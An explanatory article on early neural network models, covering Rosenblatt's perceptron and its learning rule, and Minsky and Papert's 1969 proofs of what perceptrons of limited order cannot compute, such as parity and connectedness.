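# Neural network models of the brain in the 1970s and Minsky and Papert's critique of perceptrons

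## Model neurons, learning rules and Rosenblatt's perceptron

A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass signals to one another through connections of different strengths. Since the 1940s researchers have used such networks to explain how brains perceive, remember and learn, and to build machines that do some of the same things. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Perceptrons*, a study of what one simple kind of network cannot compute. Many readers took its conclusions to apply to neural networks in general, and over the same period American funding for the field shrank. Small groups in Europe, Japan and the United States still used networks through the 1970s to model the cerebellum, memory and the visual cortex.

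Symbolic AI dominated research on intelligent machines in that decade. It treats thinking as the manipulation of explicit symbols by rules in a computer program. A symbolic program for geometry, for instance, stores statements about lines and angles and applies rules of inference to them until it reaches the theorem. A neural network has no such statements and stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections.

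In 1951, Minsky and Dean Edmonds, a physics student, built a neural network learning machine at Harvard from about three hundred vacuum tubes, with forty control knobs as its memory. Minsky moved to symbolic programs a few years later. In interviews used in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), he explained that he had decided networks either were a bad idea or would need billions of neurons, which he could not afford to build.

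### From nerve cells to model neurons

A nerve cell, or neuron, collects signals from other neurons. When enough excitation arrives within a short time, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre to further neurons. The pulse has a standard size, so at any moment a neuron either fires or does not. The contact between one neuron's fibre and the next cell is a synapse. Some synapses excite the receiving cell, others inhibit it, and they differ in strength. Most theories of how the brain learns suppose that learning consists at least partly of lasting changes in these strengths.

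In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, expressed this picture in logic. Their model neuron is either on or off, and time runs in steps. At each step the neuron counts its active excitatory inputs and fires if the count reaches a fixed threshold, but a single active inhibitory input prevents it from firing. With two excitatory inputs and a threshold of 2, the neuron fires only when both inputs are on, which is logical AND. Lowering the threshold to 1 gives OR. With three excitatory inputs and a threshold of 2, it fires when a majority of them are on. With a single inhibitory input and a threshold of 0, it fires only when that input is off, which is NOT. AND, OR and NOT are enough to build any expression of propositional logic, so networks of these neurons can compute any such expression.

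John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to design the stored-program computer, concluded in 1948 that some finite network can produce any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. But he thought nobody could write a complete description of what people accept as a triangle, including triangles with bent or half-drawn sides. He suggested that the wiring of the visual brain might itself be the simplest description. McCulloch and Pitts's basic neurons had connections of fixed value, so anyone designing a network of them to recognise triangles would have needed the description that von Neumann thought nobody could write.

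One way out was to let experience do the wiring. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb supplied the best-known proposal in 1949: if cell A repeatedly takes part in firing cell B, some growth or chemical change makes A more effective at firing B. Later writers usually put Hebb's rule as a product. If a and b stand for the activity of the two cells and w for the strength of the connection between them, then

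Δw = η · a · b

where Δw is the change in w and η (eta) is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The connection grows only when both cells are active. Hebb added that cells which often fire together would link up into a "cell assembly", a group that goes on firing for a moment after the stimulus has gone, and that such assemblies might be the physical form of an idea or an image. Nothing in the rule refers to right or wrong answers. It strengthens whatever happens together, which makes it a natural rule for learning without a teacher.

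Hebb's idea needs connections of variable strength, and this changes the McCulloch-Pitts neuron slightly. Give each connection a weight, a number that may be positive (exciting) or negative (inhibiting). If the inputs are v₁, v₂, … vₙ, each 0 or 1, and the weights are w₁, w₂, … wₙ, the unit computes the weighted sum

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

and puts out 1 if the sum equals or exceeds the threshold θ (theta), otherwise 0. Learning then means changing the w's, and the difficulty is to find a rule that changes them in the right direction.

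### Rosenblatt's machine

Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist who had taken his doctorate at Cornell University in 1956, proposed a network with such a rule in 1957 while working at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. He called it the perceptron. He meant the word as a generic name for a whole family of networks and was a little weary of people who gave it a capital letter. When they asked how Perceptron was performing, he was tempted to reply by asking after Neutron and Electron. The member of the family that matters most in what followed has signals running one way only, through three sets of units:

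- sensory units, which respond to points of light and together form a "retina";
- association units, each connected to a handful of sensory units, by connections that never change;
- response units, which add up the signals from the association units through adjustable weights and give the answer.

It has two layers of connections, but training changes only the second, so it counts as a single-layer network. The term "perceptron" on its own usually refers to this network.

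Rosenblatt's group built this design in hardware in the late 1950s. The machine, the Mark I, filled a room and had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. A small electric motor set each adjustable weight by turning a potentiometer, the kind of component behind a volume knob. The engineers wired the sensors to the association units at random through a large plugboard, with up to 40 connections for each association unit.

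Rosenblatt chose random connections because he thought the fine wiring of the cortex was largely a matter of statistics, and he wanted to show that a learning machine, unlike a digital computer, did not depend on an exact plan. In a small example from Olazaran, each association unit is randomly connected to three points of the retina, two through connections of +1 and one through a connection of −1, and has a threshold of 2. It fires when both positive points are lit and the negative point is dark. A triangle will activate some of these units and a square will activate others, while a few respond to both and many to neither. The response unit receives signals only from the association units.

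### The error-correction rule

Training goes picture by picture. The experimenter shows a picture, the machine answers, and the experimenter compares the answer o with the wanted answer t, both 0 or 1. If they agree, nothing changes. If they differ, every weight on an active input moves one step:

Δwᵢ = η (t − o) vᵢ

If the unit stays silent when it should have fired, t − o is 1 and the weights of the active inputs increase; if it fires when it should have stayed silent, t − o is −1 and they decrease. The rule doesn't change the weights of inputs that were off (vᵢ = 0), because they didn't contribute to the error. The threshold θ can be learned in the same way, because it acts like a weight of −θ on an input that is always on. θ rises by η when the unit fires wrongly and falls by η when it wrongly stays silent. Unlike Hebb's rule, this rule needs a teacher to supply the correct output.

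Take one response unit with two inputs and η = 1, and begin with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and θ = 1. These values make it an OR unit, since either input alone reaches the threshold. The teacher wants AND. He shows the four possible inputs in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), again and again. The unit makes these mistakes and no others:

| Pass | Input | Weighted sum and threshold | Mistake | New w₁, w₂, θ |
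|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1) | 1 against 1 | fires | 1, 0, 2 |
| 1 | (1,1) | 1 against 2 | silent | 2, 1, 1 |
| 2 | (0,1) | 1 against 1 | fires | 2, 0, 2 |
| 2 | (1,0) | 2 against 2 | fires | 1, 0, 3 |
| 2 | (1,1) | 1 against 3 | silent | 2, 1, 2 |
| 3 | (1,0) | 2 against 2 | fires | 1, 1, 3 |
| 3 | (1,1) | 2 against 3 | silent | 2, 2, 2 |
| 4 | (0,1) | 2 against 2 | fires | 2, 1, 3 |

On the fifth pass the four sums are 0, 1, 2 and 3 against a threshold of 3. Only the input (1,1) reaches the threshold, and since the unit makes no more errors, its weights stop changing. Before that, correcting one answer repeatedly spoils another, and in the second pass the unit gets three of its four answers wrong, more than it did at the start. A proof is needed to show that these corrections must come to an end.

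### Linear separability and the convergence theorem

The four possible input pairs can be drawn as the corners of a square, with v₁ increasing to the right and v₂ increasing upward. To compute AND, the unit must fire only at the top right corner. The final weights give the straight line 2v₁ + v₂ = 3, which passes through that corner and leaves the other three below it. Every choice of weights and threshold gives a straight line, and the unit fires on one side of it and not on the other. With three input variables the boundary is a plane cutting a cube, and with more it is a flat boundary in a higher-dimensional space.

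A classification is linearly separable if a boundary of this sort can separate its two classes. AND and OR are linearly separable, but exclusive-or, which requires the unit to fire when exactly one of two inputs is on, is not. If the four input combinations are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that should make the unit fire are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

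By Rosenblatt's perceptron convergence theorem, if a solution exists, the error-correction rule will reach one after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights and the order of the pictures, as long as each picture keeps coming back. To outline the proof, we treat the threshold as one more weight and reverse the sign of every input that should leave the unit silent. A solution is then a list of weights whose product with every input is positive. Suppose there is a solution w\*, scaled to length 1, whose product with each input is at least some positive number γ (gamma). Let R be the length of the longest input, and let the weights start at zero, with η = 1.

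Each correction adds the offending input to the weights. The product of the weights with w\* therefore grows by at least γ each time, and after k corrections it is at least kγ. The length of the weights grows much more slowly. The input that caused the mistake had a product of zero or less with the current weights, so adding it raises the squared length by at most R², and after k corrections the length is at most R√k. A product with a list of length 1 cannot exceed the length itself. So kγ ≤ R√k, which gives

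k ≤ R²/γ²

For AND, the bound is 51 corrections. Starting from zero, with the inputs in the order used above, the rule needs 11.

The theorem guarantees learning only if a solution exists. Minsky and Papert never disputed it. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, a paper that preceded their book, they described the perceptron as known to be capable of learning any discrimination "within the scope of its potential ability". They asked how wide that scope is, which the theorem does not address. The theorem also does not guarantee fast learning, because γ can be extremely small.

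In the full perceptron, the patterns of activity in the association units have to be linearly separable, rather than the pictures on the retina. With the right association units, a perceptron may therefore sort pictures that no weighted sum of retinal points could sort. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, proved that with suitable association units a perceptron of this type can solve any classification. For example, if there is an association unit for every possible picture, the response unit only has to learn the right answer for each one. But a retina of 400 points that are either on or off has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible pictures, a number with 121 digits, so the proof is of little help in judging what a machine that somebody could build would do. Much of the later quarrel was about what a perceptron can do when its association units are limited in number or in how much of the retina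 each is connected to.

### A brain model in the newspapers

Rosenblatt wanted to explain the brain. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, introduced his network in a psychology journal as a "hypothetical nervous system" and used it to address three questions: how a brain senses information about the world, in what form it remembers that information, and how the memory affects recognition and behaviour. One familiar answer to the second question was that the brain stores a coded copy of what it has seen. Rosenblatt explained that, on this view, someone who understood the code could in principle reconstruct the original scenes from their traces, as one develops a photographic negative. A trained perceptron contains no such copies, only altered weights, each of which contributes to the response to many different pictures.

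Rosenblatt's starting point was the work of the American psychologist Karl Lashley, who had found that memories seemed to be spread over the cortex, with one region able to stand in for another. Rosenblatt wanted a mechanism that behaved in the same way, and his randomly wired perceptrons did hold up well when he damaged the network or added noise to the pictures. In his 1962 book, he described the perceptron as a simplification of the brain that could be analysed, much as physicists use the "ideal gas" to simplify real gases, with complications to be added one at a time. In a popular account of the machine, he compared the understanding of the brain to the state of physics before Newton.

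On 7 July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the work, presented the perceptron to the national press at the Weather Bureau in Suitland, Maryland. The Mark I did not yet exist. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025), in *perceptron*, a book of poems and biography about Rosenblatt, conclude that the reporters probably saw a simulation running on the Bureau's IBM 704. Operators fed in punched cards, each marked with a square on its left or right half. According to the *Christian Science Monitor*, after being shown about a hundred squares, the simulated perceptron distinguished left from right with 97 per cent consistency in 100 trials. It had learned the difference from thirty or forty examples.

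That was real learning, since nobody had programmed a test for left and right, and the method (train on labelled examples, then count the correct answers) is still standard. But the task was about as easy as any this machine could be given. A unit can solve it by giving positive weight to signals from one half of the card and negative weight to signals from the other half. The perceptron had not learned what a square is, because the cards showed no other shape. Somebody had also sorted the cards into categories beforehand and supplied the correct answers during training, though one reporter wrote that the device worked "without any human training or control".

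The *New York Times* reported the prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech from one language into another. It also reported Rosenblatt as saying that in principle one could build brains that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious of their existence. A second article, on 13 July, was headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. A Tulsa newspaper mentioned Frankenstein's monster.

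Four years later Rosenblatt complained that the press had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and he said the coverage was one reason other scientists distrusted his programme. He admitted that another was the lack of mathematical rigour in his own early reports. The large claims came from Rosenblatt himself, however. His 1957 proposal to his employers had already promised that such devices would ultimately form concepts, translate languages and solve problems by inductive logic. In 1963 he told a Chicago reporter that within five years a machine could be built to do everything an office secretary and receptionist does.

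Rosenblatt thought most people had missed the perceptron's purpose. It was "first and foremost a brain model", he wrote in the preface to his 1962 book, and others were free to use its principles for pattern recognition or artificial intelligence if they found them useful. Dobson and Mosteirin read this as partly defensive, a retreat from military applications that he had indeed advertised. But he was already asking the same questions about the brain in his 1958 article, and he pursued them through much of the 1962 book. Nor was he hostile to symbolic AI. He expected his work to merge in time with the problem-solving programs of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, and thought that such a merger would show that perceptron theory had reached "psychological maturity".

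### The limits Rosenblatt listed in 1962

*Principles of Neurodynamics* had already described serious weaknesses of perceptrons before *Perceptrons* appeared. Rosenblatt showed that the three-layer machine can in principle learn any classification, but immediately added that it "clearly falls far short of biological systems". He listed five deficiencies: the machine may have to be enormous, it may learn too slowly, it depends too heavily on a teacher, it generalises poorly, and it cannot pick out the parts of a complex scene. He attributed the size mostly to the difficulty of picking out parts, and the slow learning mostly to poor generalisation.

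The perceptron generalises poorly because it relies on overlap between pictures rather than on their shape. Each association unit responds to particular points of the retina, so two pictures that light many of the same points switch on many of the same association units, and training the response to one also changes the response to the other. A triangle at the top of the retina has no points in common with the same triangle at the bottom. Rosenblatt found that a perceptron trained to tell circles from triangles in the upper half of its retina had to learn the task afresh for the lower half. When test pictures shared no points with the training pictures, he wrote, there was "essentially no generalization capability". People can recognise a triangle without having seen one in every position, but a machine that cannot do this needs very long training. Rosenblatt acknowledged that even large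 printed letters on a plain background took many samples of each.

The second weakness is in separating figure from ground, or an object from its surroundings. A three-layer perceptron shown two familiar objects at once is easily confused, because its association units respond to the whole scene and it cannot attend to one object at a time. Rosenblatt illustrated the problem with a perceptron that has to add a million digits. If it treats every sequence as a separate whole, it must be able to represent 10 to the power of 1,000,000 possibilities. A machine that could attend to one digit at a time and add it to a running total would need only about 10⁸ states, ten million for the total times ten for the digit. Reading a sentence as words, or seeing a room as a collection of objects, reduces the number of possibilities in the same way.

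The remaining difficulty was that training did not change the random connections to the association units. If these connections suited a task badly, the obvious remedy was to train them too. But the error-correction rule requires the correct output for each unit, and a teacher can supply that only for the response units. When the answer was wrong, the rule could not determine which of the 512 association units had caused the error. Rosenblatt devoted a chapter to this problem and called his solution "back-propagating error correction". The name resembles that of the method that revived neural networks in the 1980s, but the procedure was different.

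The procedure assigns errors to association units partly at random. When a response unit errs, each association unit connected to it may receive an error mark. If the association unit was on and its weight pushed the response the wrong way, it receives −1 with probability p₁. If it was off and switching it on would have helped, it receives +1 with probability p₂. If it was off and switching it on would not have helped, it receives +1 with a smaller probability p₃, because otherwise a network in which no association units fire could never become active. The ordinary error-correction rule then adjusts the connections leading into each marked unit, as if a teacher had supplied the marks.

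Rosenblatt proved that this procedure finds a solution with probability 1 in finite time whenever one exists, provided that the weights from association to response units stay within bounds. He conceded that the proof was missing a step for unbounded weights. Even for bounded weights the guarantee is weak, because it sets no limit on the time, and a blind search through a finite set of weights would have the same guarantee.

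Carl Kesler, a programmer in the group, tried the procedure on simulated perceptrons that had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. If the earlier connections changed too readily, the network became unstable and learned more slowly than with fixed connections, because the earlier connections kept shifting before the later weights could adapt to them. With gentler settings, changing the earlier connections helped. Networks of only 20 association units had to classify 40 pictures, which in many cases should have been impossible with fixed wiring. Networks with 50 connections to each association unit did worse than those with 4 when the connections were fixed, but better when the connections could change. The networks were tiny and the task was simple, but the results show that training the earlier layer could help. Rosenblatt did not regard the problem as solved, and he listed an "efficient"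 scheme for training the earlier connections fourth among the open problems at the end of the book.

He had partial answers to some of the other complaints. Nearly half of the book deals with larger perceptrons, some with a fourth layer, some with connections among the association units or back from the response units. According to his analysis, networks with a fourth layer or with connections among the association units could learn without a teacher, from moving pictures, that a shape remains the same when it shifts, and so generalise across positions. Networks with backward connections could in some conditions attend to one object in a crowded scene. Most of this was theory, and he conceded that the equations for the four-layer and cross-connected networks were so general that their implications were unclear except in the few cases he had worked out.

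Rosenblatt could not formulate two problems well enough even to start on them. These were separating figure from ground in general and recognising abstract relations, including topological ones, which depend on how the parts of a picture connect and not on their exact shape or position. He called them the "most baffling impediments" to progress towards abstract thinking, and said that they would have to wait for new insight into possible mechanisms. Whether a figure is all in one piece is a topological question of this kind, and Minsky and Papert (1969) made it a centrepiece of their book seven years later. They explained in their introduction that they kept the name "perceptron" for the machines they studied in recognition of Rosenblatt's pioneering work.

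## What Minsky and Papert proved in 1969

Minsky had doubts about perceptrons for years before he could prove much against them. He and Rosenblatt, who had gone to the same New York high school, argued publicly about the machine at conferences around 1960. By his own later account, Minsky at first doubted that the error-correction rule would always find a solution when one existed. Once he accepted the convergence theorem, he began to ask what a perceptron could not do, whatever its weights. In a 1961 survey of artificial intelligence, he wrote that randomly wired perceptrons could "probably never" recognise a class such as figures with two separate parts.

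Papert, a South African mathematician who had worked on learning with the psychologist Jean Piaget in Geneva, arrived at MIT in 1963, and Olazaran dates the joint project from about then. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) estimated that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines. They called the results "generally disappointing" and most of the writing on the subject "without scientific value". Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 people were "trying to get money to build bigger machines" although the existing ones did not seem to be making progress. Papert's essay *One AI or Many?* (1988) retells the quarrel as a fairy tale, with himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill Snow White. He admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research", and said that misleading attempts at practical applications had been using up funds and effort.

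Minsky and Papert also had a larger aim, a general theory of parallel computation that would establish when many small computations done at once can replace a long sequence of steps, and what resources this takes. They chose the perceptron as the simplest parallel machine that could do anything interesting.

The work took Minsky and Papert much longer than they expected. After about three years they laid out the book, found loose ends and went back to the mathematics. They had long been sure of their main result, on whether a figure is all in one piece, but it took many months to prove. Most of the central theorems were in print by 1967, in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*. In 1968 they circulated a chapter from page proofs, *Linear Separation and Learning*, with the note "MIT Press 1968, (we hope)". By then specialists already knew the arguments. Researchers who had worked on neural networks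 in the early 1960s told Olazaran that Minsky and Papert's criticisms had already had an effect by the middle of the decade.

### The machine and the order of a predicate

The machine in the 1969 book is an idealised version of Rosenblatt's. The retina is a grid of N points, each black or white, and the black points make up the figure. A predicate is a yes-or-no question about the figure, such as whether it is a circle. Each association unit outputs 1 or 0 depending on the colours of a fixed set of points, which it is said to "cover". As in Rosenblatt's machine, the response unit compares a weighted sum of these outputs with a threshold.

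Minsky and Papert made generous assumptions about this machine. They let an association unit compute any yes-or-no function of the points it covers, whereas Rosenblatt's units could only add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold. They also let the weights take any values, regardless of how the machine would learn them. Their proofs that no weights would work therefore hold for every learning rule.

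The association units still need some limit, because a unit that covers the whole retina could compute the answer by itself. Minsky and Papert studied two limits. In a diameter-limited perceptron, each unit covers points within a small region of the retina. In an order-limited perceptron, each unit covers at most k points, which may lie anywhere. Rosenblatt's random wiring falls under the second limit, since it could connect one association unit to points at opposite corners.

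The order of a predicate is the smallest k for which a perceptron can compute it with units that each cover no more than k points of the retina. The book gives an example of order 1, in which a seesaw has seven equally spaced places, some holding a pebble, and the predicate is whether it will tip to the right. One unit for each place is enough, with the weights −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, because the weighted sum is then the turning force. The most interesting question is whether the order of a predicate stays the same as the retina grows. If it does, units that each cover a fixed number of points can compute the predicate on a retina of any size. If it keeps rising, the units must cover more and more points, and soon they are no longer local in any useful sense.

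### Exclusive-or

Let one threshold unit have two inputs with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ. To compute exclusive-or, it must satisfy four conditions:

- both inputs off, so the unit stays silent: 0 < θ
- only the first on, so it fires: w₁ ≥ θ
- only the second on, so it fires: w₂ ≥ θ
- both on, so it stays silent: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. So no weights satisfy all four conditions.

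A perceptron can compute exclusive-or if it has an added association unit that covers both inputs and fires only when both are on. With weights of 1 for each input, −2 for the new unit and a threshold of 1, the sums for no input, one input and two inputs are 0, 1 and 0. Exclusive-or therefore has order 2, and the claim that a perceptron cannot compute it is true only when every association unit covers a single point. In their 1967 paper, Minsky and Papert called the corresponding proof for the opposite function, which tests whether the two inputs are the same, "almost trivial". They used it to introduce a method that works on larger retinas, where writing out all the inequalities would be infeasible.

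### Parity

The parity predicate is true when the number of black points on the retina is odd. For two points it is the same as exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved that its order on a retina of N points is N, so at least one association unit must take input from every point.

The proof begins by replacing the association units with simpler ones called masks. A mask fires only when all the points it covers are black. Any yes-or-no function of k points equals a weighted sum of masks that each cover at most k points. For example, the exclusive-or of two points equals the first plus the second minus twice the mask that covers both. So if a perceptron whose units each depend on at most k points could compute parity, a perceptron whose units are masks of at most k points could too.

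A machine that computes the parity of three points, A, B and C, using only masks of one and two points would have six weights, one for each point and one for each pair. Swapping A and B in a picture does not change the number of black points, so if a set of weights works, the same set with A and B exchanged also works. The three points can be arranged in six ways, which gives six working sets of weights. For a picture with an odd number of black points, the sums from all six sets reach the threshold, and so does their average. For an even number, all six sums fall short, and so does their average. A machine with the averaged weights would therefore still compute parity, but it would have only two different weights, b₁ for each point and b₂ for each pair.

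A picture with n black points switches on n single-point masks and n(n−1)/2 pairs. For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 the conditions are:

- 0 < θ
- b₁ ≥ θ
- 2b₁ + b₂ < θ
- 3b₁ + 3b₂ ≥ θ

Multiplying the third condition by 3 and subtracting the fourth gives 3b₁ < 2θ. But the second condition gives 3b₁ ≥ 3θ, which is a contradiction because θ is positive. So masks of one and two points are not enough, and a mask on all three points is necessary.

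On a retina of N points, the same averaging leaves one weight for each size of mask. A picture with n black points contains "n choose j" groups of j black points, where "n choose j" is n(n−1)…(n−j+1) divided by j!, a polynomial of degree j in n. If no mask covers more than k points, the whole sum, less the threshold, is a polynomial in n of degree at most k. It has to be negative at 0, positive or zero at 1, negative at 2, and so on up to N. Adding a tiny constant makes any zeros positive, so the polynomial then changes sign N times. A polynomial of degree at most k can change sign at most k times, so k must be at least N.

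The averaging step is a special case of the group invariance theorem, which much of the book relies on. Suppose that certain rearrangements of the retina never change a predicate's answer, and that they map the set of association units to itself. Then if any weights work, there are working weights that are equal for all units that the rearrangements map to one another. For parity, every rearrangement qualifies. For geometrical predicates, the natural choice is shifts of the whole picture, because moving a triangle does not change its shape. If the perceptron has order 1 and shifts never change its answer, every point must have the same weight, so it can only compare the number of black points with a fixed number.

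### How fast the weights grow

A perceptron that has all the masks can compute parity, and the weights follow from a short identity. For n black points,

If n points are black, then (−1)ⁿ = (1 − 2)ⁿ, which equals the sum of (−2)^|S| over all subsets S of the black points.

Each subset of the black points corresponds to one mask that fires, and the mask's weight is −2 raised to the power of the subset's size. For three black points, the terms are 1 for the empty set, −6 for the three single points, +12 for the three pairs and −8 for the triple, which add up to −1. Reversing the signs, halving, and dropping the constant gives a machine whose sum is 1 when n is odd and 0 when n is even. Its weights are 1 for single points, −2 for pairs, 4 for triples, −8 for groups of four, and so on.

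A machine built from masks cannot compute parity with smaller weights on average. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, works through the book's proof. If the sum is to be at least 1 for odd pictures and at most 0 for even ones, the masks that cover M + 1 points must have an average weight of at least 2ᴹ in size. The weights in the identity are exactly this size. (The 1967 paper asks for a gap of 2 instead of 1, so its bound is twice as large.) Only one mask covers the whole retina, so the bound applies to that mask's own weight, which must be at least 524,288 in size on a retina of 20 points. Minsky and Papert also proved that a parity machine built from masks needs every one of them, which for 20 points means more than a million units.

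This slows learning. The mask on the whole retina fires only when every point is black, so the error-correction rule can change its weight only when the machine misjudges the all-black picture, and then only by one step. On a retina of 20 points, with steps of 1, the machine must misjudge that picture at least 524,288 times. The 1967 paper describes a "practically fatal effect" on learning machines. The convergence theorem still holds, but it sets no limit on how long learning takes. Minsky and Papert wanted researchers to compare the speed of learning with that of a blind search through every possible setting.

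The weights would also need a lot of storage. At 20 bits per weight, a parity machine for 20 points must store about 21 million bits, while a plain list of all the pictures with an even number of black points takes about 10.5 million, so the machine has hardly learned a rule. Minsky and Papert concluded that no simple analogue device could hold the whole range of weights for retinas of more than about 20 points. This was a problem for anyone who hoped to scale up a machine like the Mark I, which stored its weights in motor-driven potentiometers.

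Large weights also turn up in questions more natural than telling odd from even. A perceptron of fixed order can test whether a pattern on a line is symmetrical, wherever the pattern lies. In the construction that Liu reproduces, the weights grow roughly as the square of d factorial, where d is the length of the pattern. For a length of 10, that is about 13 trillion. Low order therefore doesn't guarantee that a perceptron can be built.

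### Is the figure all in one piece?

Minsky and Papert call a figure connected if one can get from any of its black squares to any other through black squares that share an edge. In 1962 Rosenblatt had counted such topological questions among the hardest problems remaining in perceptron theory. The proof that diameter-limited perceptrons cannot determine whether a figure is connected uses four pictures.

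A figure can be made from three long horizontal bars, one above another, and two short uprights. The upright at the left end joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar, and the upright at the right end does the same. When both uprights join the middle bar to the top one, the bottom bar is separate and the figure is in two pieces. Moving just one upright down, left or right, connects all three bars into a single winding figure. Moving both down leaves the top bar separate, so the figure is in two pieces again.

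Suppose the threshold is 10 and the first picture gives a sum of 8. Moving either upright alone produces a figure in one piece, so each move must add at least 2 to the sum. If the bars are long enough, no association unit covers parts of both ends, so moving one upright changes the sum by the same amount whether or not the other has moved. Moving both therefore gives a sum of at least 12, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as being in one piece. Other numbers lead to the same result. This is the exclusive-or argument with the two uprights as the inputs, and it holds however cleverly each unit analyses its own small region.

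The same reasoning shows that a diameter-limited perceptron cannot tell whether a picture contains exactly one black point. A single point must push the sum over the threshold, and a second point far away pushes it further, so the perceptron also accepts the picture with two points.

Minsky and Papert's lesson for physiologists was that an animal that can judge connectedness must do more than add up signals from its receptor cells at its synapses, because all the receptor cells then known responded to a limited area. This argument excludes only the simplest arrangement in the brain, a single stage of adding after the receptors, and Minsky and Papert said they were not proposing perceptrons as models of how the brain computes.

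Order-limited perceptrons are harder to deal with, because a unit may cover one point at each end of the bars. Minsky and Papert first proved a result about a simpler problem they called "one-in-a-box". Part of the retina is divided into m separate boxes, and the perceptron must decide whether every box contains at least one black point. For a single box, it is enough to give each point a weight of 1 and set the threshold at 1. For m boxes of 4m² points each, the order is at least m.

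Two boxes are enough to show why. Rearranging the points inside a box never changes the answer, so averaging leaves a polynomial in x₁ and x₂, the numbers of black points in the boxes. Now choose a series of pictures with x₁ = (t − 1)² and x₂ = (t − 3)²:

| t | Black points in box 1 | Black points in box 2 | One in each box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
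| 3 | 4 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | yes |

The answer changes four times. With units that cover one point each, the polynomial contains only x₁, x₂ and a constant, so it is a quadratic in t and changes sign at most twice. In general, m boxes require 2m sign changes. Units that cover at most k points give a polynomial of degree at most 2k in t, so k must be at least m.

Minsky and Papert reduced the box problem to connectedness using a figure made of 2m + 1 rows of squares. The odd-numbered rows are entirely black, and the even-numbered rows serve as the boxes. The figure is connected exactly when every even-numbered row contains at least one black square, which joins the black rows above and below it. Any perceptron that could judge connectedness could therefore solve the box problem, so its order must be at least m. A larger retina can hold more and longer rows, so the order of connectedness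 rises without limit as the retina grows.

This proof gives only a weak bound for a particular retina. The order grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points, and a 100 by 100 retina has room for five boxes of 100 squares, so the proof shows only that the order is at least 5. Minsky and Papert knew that the order was much higher, and in a note added to the 1967 paper at the proof stage they reported a bound that grows as the square root. They found a still stronger bound for a toroidal retina, whose left edge joins its right edge and whose top joins its bottom. There they constructed figures that are in one piece or two depending on whether the number of switches in a certain position is odd or even. That turns connectedness into parity, and the order becomes a fixed fraction of the number of points. The 1967 paper puts the fraction at a twelfth, which is 833 for 10,000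 points. In the book they write that on a 100 by 100 toroidal retina, any perceptron for connectedness needs units that cover "many hundreds of points".

The number of ways to choose 833 points out of 10,000 has more than 1,200 digits. Rosenblatt's machine had 512 association units, each with at most 40 random connections. Even a bigger machine would have no realistic chance of getting the right units at random. Minsky and Papert disputed the hope that a large random collection of units would be good enough for any task.

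### Two easy questions that make a hard one

Unlike one-in-a-box, which combines many easy questions, the book's separate AND/OR theorem needs only two. If the retina is divided into three equal regions A, B and C, whether A contains more black points than C is a question of order 1, with weights of +1 for points in A and −1 for points in C. The same is true of B and C. But the order of the question whether both A and B contain more black points than C grows without limit as the retina grows, and so does the order of the question whether at least one of them does.

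The reason is geometrical. Averaging turns the machine's sum into a polynomial in the numbers of black points, a, b and c. If a − c is plotted along one axis and b − c along the other, the pictures for which the answer is yes fill one quarter of the plane, bordered by a right-angled corner. A polynomial that changes sign across half of a straight line also changes sign across the other half, but here the answer is no on both sides of that other half. On a small retina, a polynomial of high enough degree can still fit the finite number of points that matter, but the required degree grows without limit as the retina grows. In *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*, Bruce and Easdown (1992) repaired a flaw in the original proof and obtained a stronger theorem that includes Minsky and Papert's as a special case.

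A further threshold unit that took the two separate answers as inputs would solve the problem, as Minsky and Papert said in 1967. But their theorems do not cover a machine with this extra unit, and in the book's last chapter they judged, without proof, that the extension to many layers would be "sterile".

### What perceptrons of low order can do

*Perceptrons* also contains positive results, some of them surprising. Convexity looks like a property of the whole figure, but it has order at most 3. A figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A perceptron can test this with one unit for each pair of points, which fires when both points are black and the point midway between them is white. Each unit works independently. The figure is convex if no unit fires, and a single firing unit is enough to show that it is not.

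Testing whether a figure has exactly M black points has order 2. The number of black points n equals M only if (n − M)² is zero, and n² is n plus twice the number of black pairs, so weights on points and pairs are enough. Recognizing solid rectangles with sides along the grid has order 3. So does recognizing hollow squares, although comparing two sides would seem to need four points. Recognizing the outline of a complete circle has order 4, since three points determine a circle and a fourth can be checked against it. Symmetry about an axis fixed in advance has order 2, but symmetry about an unspecified axis almost certainly has no bounded order, though Minsky and Papert had not proved this in 1967.

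Perceptrons of bounded order can compute some topological properties. The Euler number of a figure, which is its number of pieces minus its number of holes, equals the number of black squares minus the number of neighbouring black pairs plus the number of solid two-by-two blocks. A ring of eight squares around an empty one gives 8 − 8 + 0 = 0, for one piece with one hole. Each term covers at most four points, so a perceptron of order 4 can compare the Euler number with a fixed value. It cannot distinguish a single solid piece from two pieces of which one has a hole, because both have the Euler number 1. As Liu sets out, perceptrons of bounded order can compute only those topological properties that depend on the Euler number alone.

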